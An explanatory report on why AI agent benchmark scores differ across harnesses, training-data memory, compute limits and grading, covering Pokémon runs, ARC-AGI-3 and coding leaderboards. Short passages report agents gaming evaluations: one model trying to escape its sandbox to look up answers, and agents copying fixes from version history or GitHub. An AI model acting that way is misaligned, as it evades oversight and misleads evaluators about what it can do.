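While preparing the logs for publication, qingze read the model's reasoning and became less impressed. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and that it would later have to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City. The game first mentioned the parcel 141 turns later. On Route 3, the model recognised a minor trainer from his famous line about shorts and tried to recall his team. The game's on-screen text was all in Chinese, but the model's notes and reasoning used English names, including "Viridian" 304 times.

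The system prompt had told the model, in capitals, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Probably no model could fully obey this, since even recognising a health bar takes prior knowledge. A thin harness that leaves out the walkthrough doesn't solve the problem either, because the model has read plenty of walkthroughs in training.

To see how much this knowledge helped, qingze ran a control with the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. In 763 turns, including three attempts from the beginning, Fable 5 never got past Route 29, which is close to the start. It knew the general errand but much less of the detail. In qingze's view, this shows that the model's fluency depends on how well it remembers a game, not on how well it sees.

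The control is too weak to show that. Crystal is an older game for a handheld with a smaller, coarser screen, so the model may have seen less. The control also covered only one route in one game, and the session ended because the API credits ran out. Fable 5 had correctly worked out that the route's ledges can only be crossed downwards, but it still needed to find the gap, and remembering more of the plot wouldn't have helped it do that.

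Memory seems to have played a more limited role in the FireRed run. Fable 5 could identify where to go next and whom to talk to, but after beating the trainers in Viridian Forest it took another 702 turns to reach Pewter City, more than a third of the run. It spent some of those turns catching a Pikachu, but a model with a tile-by-tile memory of the forest would still have left much sooner. This fits qingze's description, in which the model uses memory for the overall route and vision for the individual steps.

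The same doubt applies to the Gemini and GPT wins, because Red, Blue and FireRed are set in the same region, which fans have documented for decades. An open-weight Qwen model that qingze tried on Crystal misidentified its location as Pallet Town, where Red and Blue begin. A comparison between the leading models can still be fair if they all know these games about equally well, but a win is weak evidence of how a model would do in a game absent from its training data. To test that, qingze proposes altering the game's geography so that remembered directions would be wrong.

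### Jev and its guide

The winner in September 2026 was Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe that cannot write sentences. It receives a text description of a situation and a set of questions, and returns choices or scores with probabilities. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and usually answers within half a second. According to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. The company has published no model card or benchmark scores.

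Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev finished the game in under a week. Opus 4.7 had needed 325 hours, almost two weeks. Judged by these times alone, Jev, which can't add, looks like a better player than Opus 4.7, one of the strongest language models of that spring.

But the harness did most of what the Claude models had found difficult. It read the game's memory, found the paths and presented Jev with a list of options. It also contained a guide to the game. The developer, Mathiesen, acknowledges this in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, where Professor Oak explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". That is a fair summary of the harness, though it also leads into an advertisement for an assistant that guides users through software, made by Mathiesen's employer, Frigade.

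According to Downing, Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through dead ends. The agent therefore had help from a much stronger model at the points where other runs had stalled. The office building that held up Opus 4.5 would hardly be an obstacle to an agent that has a guide mentioning the Card Key and can use a pathfinder to reach it.

This leaves open how much Jev itself contributed. Even a scripted bot can finish Red, so a player doesn't need to be clever to win in a harness with this much built in. A simple control would replace Jev with a random choice from the same list. If the random player also won, the win would be due to whoever wrote the list, but if it got stuck, that would show that Jev's judgment contributed. The answer also depends on how often Opus 5 stepped in, and whether it gave Jev a few hints or permanently changed the harness.

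The project still has value. TypeSafe's customers presumably want a fast, cheap model that picks from options prepared by other software, and for them the performance of the whole agent matters most. Mathiesen also published the source code, so others can check what the harness supplied, which Anthropic didn't make possible for FireRed.

### Games without a walkthrough

Fable 5's knowledge of the game came from training, and Jev's came from the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to rule out both sources by using new games without instructions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an agent receives grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels and a list of available actions. It has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win.

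The score measures efficiency as well as success. An agent gets credit only for levels it completes, with more credit for later levels and less if it takes more actions than a human baseline. Humans can solve all the games.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in a harness that Strands built with its open-source agent toolkit. The model's official score was 30.16%.

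The Strands harness works in a loop:

1. It writes the current grid to a text file and adds it to a log of the whole game.
2. Opus 5 searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and checks its ideas about the rules against what has happened so far.
3. The model saves a list of planned actions to a file.
4. The harness checks the list, carries out the actions and records the results.

Across 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts this way and never received a screenshot. The harness supplied the log and the means to run code, but Opus 5 had to work out each game's rules itself. This is a very different kind of help from Jev's guide. The post gives neither the cost nor the number of attempts the score took.

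凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) describes a similar result that Jeremy Berman, an independent developer, got a few weeks earlier with an even simpler setup. Berman gave Opus 5 a standard Claude Code environment, a command for taking actions and a log, with no internet access. It scored 96.2% at a total cost of $540. The model wrote programs to parse the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23, and working simulators of 9.

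### Which harnesses the official list allows

To explain the low official score, Strands Agents writes that Anthropic "isn't permitted to use a harness". This isn't quite right. The testing policy of ARC Prize describes two harnesses, and the organisation labels each result with the one it used:

- The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.
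- The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own features for managing context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

By default, neither gives the model code execution or other extra tools. ARC Prize rules out web search, which could leak the secret games. Opus 5 therefore had no shell or Python in its official run, while Strands gave it both.

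ARC Prize lists systems that use other people's harnesses separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The systems must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize usually doesn't verify their scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, warns readers not to treat those scores as evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

The official rules have loosened since the launch. The Decoder reported then that the official list included only models tested through their APIs, with an identical system prompt and no custom harness. By September, ARC Prize was also publishing Provider Adapter results.

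*When the harness decides success* (2026) examined the code of the two official harnesses and found several differences. The Standard harness sends back earlier observations and replies but leaves out the model's reasoning. When the context gets too long, it drops the oldest turns, whereas the Provider Adapter summarises them. Only the Standard harness includes an instruction to take notes. Any of these differences may contribute to a gap between the two scores.

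That gap can be very large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for one model in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

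News reports mostly quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different rows. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. More effort raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but barely changed it in the Provider Adapter harness, where it was already close to 100%.

Fortune (2026) noticed that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave it as 99.99%. The choice of row may also explain this difference, since the first number matches the result at max effort and the second is close to the result at high effort. OpenAI told Fortune that harness and reasoning level, among other factors, "inform evals".

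### How much of the gain is the harness?

The scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to compare because they come from two sets of games. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set for official tests, and everyone else has to use the 25 public games. Sol's figures in the first two public rows come from an OpenAI test reported by Agentpedia.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.16% |
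| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Berman's, with Claude Code | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Strands | 99.95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Generic | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Berman's, with Codex | 73.7% |

A difference between the public and semi-private games is unlikely to account for most of a 70-point gap, since Sol went from 13.3% to 73.7% on the public games alone. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private set. Sol instead scored higher on the public games, even in a generic harness, though the effort settings may have differed. Developers may also have tuned their harnesses to the public games, or newer models may have seen them in training.

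The model also matters a great deal. In May 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to play the games with memory and code execution. It scored 5.2%, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. Code tools were evidently not enough without a model that could use them well. Keeping a model's reasoning is not enough either, since it took Sol only to 38.3%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role, because Astra solved the games and the harness stopped discarding its work.

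Strands makes another comparison with little evidence to support it. It describes Opus 5 as weaker than Fable 5 and says that Fable 5 failed to complete every ARC puzzle. But Willison noted in September that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result.

### Bare models or ordinary tools

ARC Prize wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who built the software around it. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from a test with Duke University, described by The Decoder. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness handmade for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Anyone who saw only the first score would have badly misjudged how well the agent handles something new.

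A minimal harness also keeps the ranking from becoming a contest between engineering budgets. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", as Noqta quotes him, but treats general-purpose API settings differently. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the official list will eventually reflect good harness ideas, because companies build them into their models. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique outsiders added to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

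Tools also give a model new ways to cheat. When Berman ran Sol in the same setup, with Codex in place of Claude Code, Sol tried to escape the sandbox and look for answers online in 7 of 25 sessions, something Opus 5 never did.

One argument for ordinary tools is that people use these models with them. OpenAI points out that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model's features and quirks. A score obtained without those features may be a poor guide to what a customer can expect. A shell, a log and a text editor are standard equipment for an agent, and they contain no hints about ARC's games, so the objection to handmade strategies hardly applies to them.

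The Standard harness treats all models alike, but it disadvantages models that do most of their work in hidden reasoning and write little of it down. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI systems in the same way, so that nobody has extra information or context. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so by that policy the Provider Adapter harness is the fairer test.

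The same principle counts against the Strands result, though. Human players can't write a simulator and search through thousands of moves before acting. The score counts only actions in the game, so this computation doesn't affect it. A score of 99.95% shows that Opus 5 with a computer can work out unfamiliar games and play them efficiently. This is impressive, and probably more relevant to paid work than the official score, but the human baseline measures a different ability.

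The Standard harness is also worth keeping for a practical reason. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 100% with a provider adapter. That version of the test can therefore no longer separate the strongest models.

There is no score for Opus 5 with code tools on games that its developers and Strands have never seen. ARC Prize could produce one, because the Strands code is public and ARC Prize sometimes verifies exceptional open-source entries from the community list by running them on the semi-private set. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts the result if the two scores are within 15 points of each other.

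## Coding leaderboards: the same model with different scores

People who want an agent for paid work are more likely to check a coding leaderboard than a game. On each of three well-known coding benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench), one model can have several published scores, which often differ by more than the scores of two competing models.

### What the tests ask for

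SWE-bench takes its problems from real bug reports for open-source programs. The agent receives a report and the program's code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers screened in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also recite the original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training.

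OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collected 1,865 problems, some of which could take a professional hours or days, from 41 code repositories. Most published scores cover the 731 public problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the best score on these had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

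Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, tests and a reference solution. In one task quoted in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent has to train a model on Yelp reviews. The model has to be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of 0.62 on reviews the agent hasn't seen. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each have 89 tasks, and the maintainers have since moved on to version 4.0.

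### How the scores reach the public

Developers usually test their own models and publish the scores at launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the model 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro without naming a harness beside the figure. News reports then list such scores side by side. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* lists GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%.

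Independent evaluators and the benchmarks' maintainers also run the tests. They often use the same harness for every model, while a developer can choose the harness that suits its model. The set of tasks can also differ. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues.

The choice of figures can decide who comes first. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares two companies' numbers for Terminal-Bench 2.1. By OpenAI's, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.4%. Anthropic put Fable 5 at 84.3% and GPT-5.5 at about 81 to 83%. So each company's figures had its own model ahead. (Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 includes fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials.)

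### GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.6

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests models on SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the setup, in which every model runs in Terminus-2, a harness that provides a command line and no special tools. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to try to reproduce the score OpenAI reported.

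| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, in Terminus-2 | CAIS, in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 in the shared harness. Of this 10.5-point change, 7.2 points come from GPT-5.4's lower score in the shared harness and 3.3 from Opus 4.6's higher one.

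GPT-5.4 lost 4.2 of the 7.2 points when CAIS replaced Codex with Terminus-2. The other 3.0 points were already missing when CAIS used Codex, so the choice between the two harnesses can't explain them. CAIS may have used a different version of Codex, different settings or smaller machines, or the score may have been lower by chance.

Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2 is also 2 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in Codex, so the order changes even if GPT-5.4 keeps the harness its developer built for it. The table therefore doesn't quite support the claim that the harness reversed the ranking.

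How much of this could be luck? If each score comes from one pass through the 731 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{731}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

and the difference between two such scores has one of about 2.6 points. The 6.2-point lead in Terminus-2 is more than twice that, so it is probably real. The 2-point lead and the unexplained 3 points could both be chance.

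The same goes for Opus 4.6's 3.3-point lead over Anthropic's own figure. Still, it shows that developers don't always report the most flattering number and that a plain harness doesn't always hold a model back. Opus 4.5's two scores were almost the same, at 51.4% from CAIS and 51.6% from Anthropic.

Cheating may also explain why evaluators report different scores. An agent with a command line can look through the project's version history, where the real fix may already be stored, or download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS found agents doing both, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a model for scientific work, also altered the official test environment to keep the fixes out of reach. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench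 Pro because some models had copied fixes from the history. Two evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same model and harness if only one has closed these loopholes.

### When the small model catches up

CAIS ran two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 in both harnesses as well.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
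| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

Mini leads nano by 0.9 points in Terminus-2, but nano leads mini by 1.4 points in Codex. This reversal is weak, since both leads are well within the range of chance and mini is ahead by 2 points in OpenAI's own figures.

The differences in the last column are much harder to dismiss. Nano, the smallest of the three, is 13.1 points behind the full model in Terminus-2 but only 2.6 behind in Codex. A buyer would probably pay for the full model after seeing the Terminus-2 result, but might well not after seeing the Codex one.

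Epoch AI had reported a similar pattern in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the underlying chart, in which the two models' scores in three harnesses ranged from about 55% to 72%. Epoch AI concluded that the harness matters more than any other part of the benchmark's setup, especially for weaker models. (It also found large differences between the companies that host a model, which is a separate problem.)

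These figures are for models that their developers have since replaced. CAIS found a gap of 25 points, rather than 11, between GPT-5's scores with Codex and Terminus-2 on SWE-bench Pro.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to solved

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. The agent receives the paper's code, has to install its dependencies and run it, and then answers questions about the output. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose organisers built a standard harness for each benchmark to compare models fairly. The CORE-Bench harness is called CORE-Agent.

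In late 2025, HAL published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the organisers that the model did far better in a harness based on Claude Code. They checked his results and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which gives these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
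| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 scores lower than the model it replaced when both run in CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher when both run in Claude Code. Running Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code, compared with $169 in CORE-Agent.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain. The scores move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks, and each comes from a single run. The standard error is about 7 points, so Opus 4.1's higher score with CORE-Agent, a difference of four tasks, may be due to chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

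The score rose from 78% to 95% because of better grading, not a change of harness, after the organisers checked the failures by hand. Some tests had penalised tiny rounding differences, and others had rejected reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. One task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Nobody had noticed most of these problems when the best agents scored around 20%. The organisers describe regrading only Opus 4.5's answers, so the 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table.

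The organisers were unsure why the harness made such a difference. Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered a stronger one. The second explanation would be an example of the stale assumptions Anthropic warns about in harness design. Either way, the result doesn't fit Epoch AI's remark that weaker models depend most on the harness, because here the strongest model gained the most.

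HAL's organisers had assumed that one harness could serve all models about equally well. They wrote that this assumption might no longer hold, and began to consider finding a suitable harness for each model.

### Plain harnesses give more repeatable scores

Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran several models in both Terminus-2 and each developer's own harness, and published the scores, with margins of 2 to 3 points, on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard.

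| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's own harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

Most models score a little higher in their developer's harness. The order of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 reverses, but their scores in the developers' harnesses are so close that this means little. The order of the two Gemini models also reverses, by wider margins. Gemini 3 Pro leads its successor by 4.1 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.4 in Gemini CLI, Google's harness.

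Vals AI, an independent evaluator, also tested five of these models in Terminus-2. Its scores are all within 3 points of the maintainers', and for Fable 5 the difference is 0.1. The gaps are larger in the developers' own harnesses. Vals AI reports 69.7% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 9 points below the maintainers' result, and 57.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 26 points below. As a result, GPT-5.5 scores higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 on the maintainers' board but much lower on Vals AI's.

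Both evaluators label that harness "Codex", but they very likely ran it differently. One possible explanation is a difference in reasoning effort. Epoch AI warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some of these products set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct. Vals AI's Codex runs averaged 3 minutes and 22 seconds per task, less than half as long as its Terminus-2 runs with the same model. That would fit a lower effort setting, but a more efficient harness would also finish sooner.

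One good practical reason to use a plain harness is that two evaluators have fewer ways to set it up differently. Terminus-2, for example, is little more than a loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal window, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains.

### Memory and processor limits

Even the same model in the same harness can get a different score on a different computer. Anthropic investigated this in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

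Terminal-Bench lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed exactly that amount and shut a task down as soon as it used more. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed short bursts above the recommendation. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

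| Limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

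One task, fitting a statistical model known as a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the installation uses it all up and the attempt ends before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second group and could change a ranking even if the models and the harness stay the same.

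On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline amount raised the score by only 1.54 points. CAIS gave each SWE-bench Pro task 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. If OpenAI's machines were larger, that might explain part of the missing 3 points for GPT-5.4 in Codex, but probably not all of them.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold seems about right for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it is too low when the harnesses also differ, given the gaps of 5, 8 and 26 points described above.

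Terminal-Bench (2026) has since fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, including eight that had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the revision, the most of any pair of agent and model the maintainers tested. Terminal-Bench 4.0 then used Anthropic's method to set new limits and gave agents eight hours per task, so that the leading models rarely or never run out of time. Evaluators now have to run the agents again when the first number of the benchmark's version changes, but only have to regrade the saved work when the second number changes.

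### Harnesses built with unequal effort

Codex and Terminus-2 differ in their instructions, their tools and how they handle a long history. CAIS's results show that GPT-5.4 nano does much better in Codex, but they can't show which of these differences is responsible.

The two harnesses also had different purposes. Terminal-Bench introduced the first Terminus because products such as Claude Code don't accept every model, and kept it "intentionally simple" to serve as a neutral test-bed. OpenAI develops Codex as a commercial product and can train its models to use it. GPT-5.4's score in Codex therefore partly reflects the work of a product team, while Terminus-2 has no comparable team.

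A plain harness can also favour some models over others. A model trained mainly with its developer's tools may do poorly with a bare command line, while a rival with more varied training does well. That could be why the GPT models lose so much in Terminus-2 and the Claude models in CAIS's tests don't. But CAIS has no results for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, where it might have gained just as much as the GPT models did in theirs.

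Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and the leading products to find out what the best agents can do. Recent leaderboards tend to test the products. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Fable 5 in Claude Code. It had no results for either model in a shared harness, so the models themselves might still be several points apart even though the two products nearly tied.

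Some developers now check their setup against a public one. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page reports that the company got 52.3% for the older Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 51.8% on the public leaderboard. This is good evidence that Anthropic's figures for Claude models are comparable with the leaderboard's. But the page's scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, so the Opus 5 check doesn't show what those models would have scored in Anthropic's setup.

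## Experiments that run every model in every harness

Coding leaderboards usually leave some combinations of model and harness untested. A crossed design tests every combination by having each model attempt the same tasks in every harness. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026 and reached different conclusions about whether the model or the harness matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of models, harnesses and tasks.

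### Splitting the variance

Let $B_{mh}$ be the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Each score in the table is a sum of four parts:

$$B_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the remainder, which is positive when a model scores higher in a harness than $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$.

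The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from $\mu$. The $\alpha$ values average to zero, as do the $\beta$ values, and the $\gamma$ values average to zero in every row and column. The variances therefore add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{Var}(\alpha) + \operatorname{Var}(\beta) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the shares due to the model, the harness and the interaction. If testers run each model-harness pair several times, they can also separate out the variation between runs, as Wang and colleagues do in *MedicalHarness*. Otherwise that variation ends up in the other three terms, mostly in the interaction if the table is large.

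### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design, ran a three-by-three grid on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, testing each model-harness pair twice. Their minimal harness, H1, passes the model its entire history and doesn't retry when a tool fails. H2 summarises older steps, shortens the tool descriptions and retries. H3 also has the model check its work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier saved state.

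The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. All 1,800 attempts cost $216, so running every model in every harness can be cheap when the tasks are short.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| **Average** | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

For example, Kimi K2.6's average is 0.9 points below the overall average of 58.1, and H2's is 0.1 below it. Without an interaction, Kimi K2.6 would score 58.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 57.1 in H2. It actually scores 59.0, so the interaction is +1.9 points.

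Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with two other quantities. The harness variance of a model is the variance along its row. GPT-5.4 averages 59.0, and its three scores are 4.0 below, 0.5 below and 4.5 above that:

$$\frac{(-4.0)^2 + (-0.5)^2 + 4.5^2}{3} = \frac{36.5}{3} \approx 12.17$$

The figures for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are 29.56 and 13.72, so the average is 18.48. The model variance of a harness is the variance down its column, and it averages 2.37. The paper's main result is the ratio of the two averages, 18.48 / 2.37 ≈ 7.8.

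The ratio is a little hard to interpret because both averages include the interaction, as Wang and colleagues prove. In this grid, the interaction makes up 1.81 of the 2.37 points of "model variance". The three-way split is clearer. The model accounts for 3% of the variance, the harness for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

Zhang and colleagues also report ranking reversals in six of nine comparisons, which cover three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses. Six is the most that three harnesses allow. If GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in H1 and H2 but loses in H3, their order reverses between H1 and H3 and between H2 and H3, but not between H1 and H2. Six reversals therefore mean that each pair of models ranked one way in two harnesses and the opposite way in the third.

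### Close models and distant harnesses

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often influences performance more than the model does. They limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and say that the ratio of 7.8 may not hold elsewhere. But their design made a high ratio likely, because they chose the three models for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built the harnesses to differ in how well they keep an agent on track.

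The ratio depends heavily on which harnesses and models are included. Without H1, it drops from 7.8 to 3.3. If the grid had also included a fourth model that scored 15 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the ratio would be 0.43, which would support the opposite conclusion.

Limiting the comparison to similar models is reasonable, since readers mostly need help choosing between models that are close. But when the models were chosen for their similarity, it is not very surprising that switching between them changes little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the leaderboard they used to judge similarity also depends on harnesses.

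If the 200 attempts in each cell were independent, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for a cell and about 4.9 points for the difference between two cells. The gaps between models in the same harness range from 0.5 to 5 points, so any of them could be due to chance. These standard errors are rough for two reasons. All the models attempted the same tasks, which makes the differences between them more precise, but running a task a second time adds less information than running a new one.

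The paper's appendix gives the two runs separately:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 |

Every model improves from H1 to H2 and again from H2 to H3 in both runs, so the harness effect is very likely real, at least for these harnesses. The reversals are much less certain. Only three of the six appear in both runs, and two of the other three depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 in H2, which it did by a single task in one run and not at all in the other.

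### What larger grids find

Three larger studies used harnesses that people already work with, such as Codex, instead of versions built for contrast.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning up sales data. Ordinary code checked the files the agents produced and gave partial credit. Each combination ran once.

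*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every combination of four models and four harnesses, with four attempts at each task. Two of its six benchmarks require a model that can process images, which one of the four can't do, so the main comparison covers the other three. That comparison has 72 configurations and 35,472 scheduled attempts.

For *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each.

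The table gives the shares of variance for each set of tasks. The shares for *MedicalHarness* come from the paper, and the others come from applying the formula above to the published average scores. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three grid | 100 coding tasks | 3% | 88% | 9% | Not separated |
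| *Harness-Bench* | General work, ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% | Not separated |
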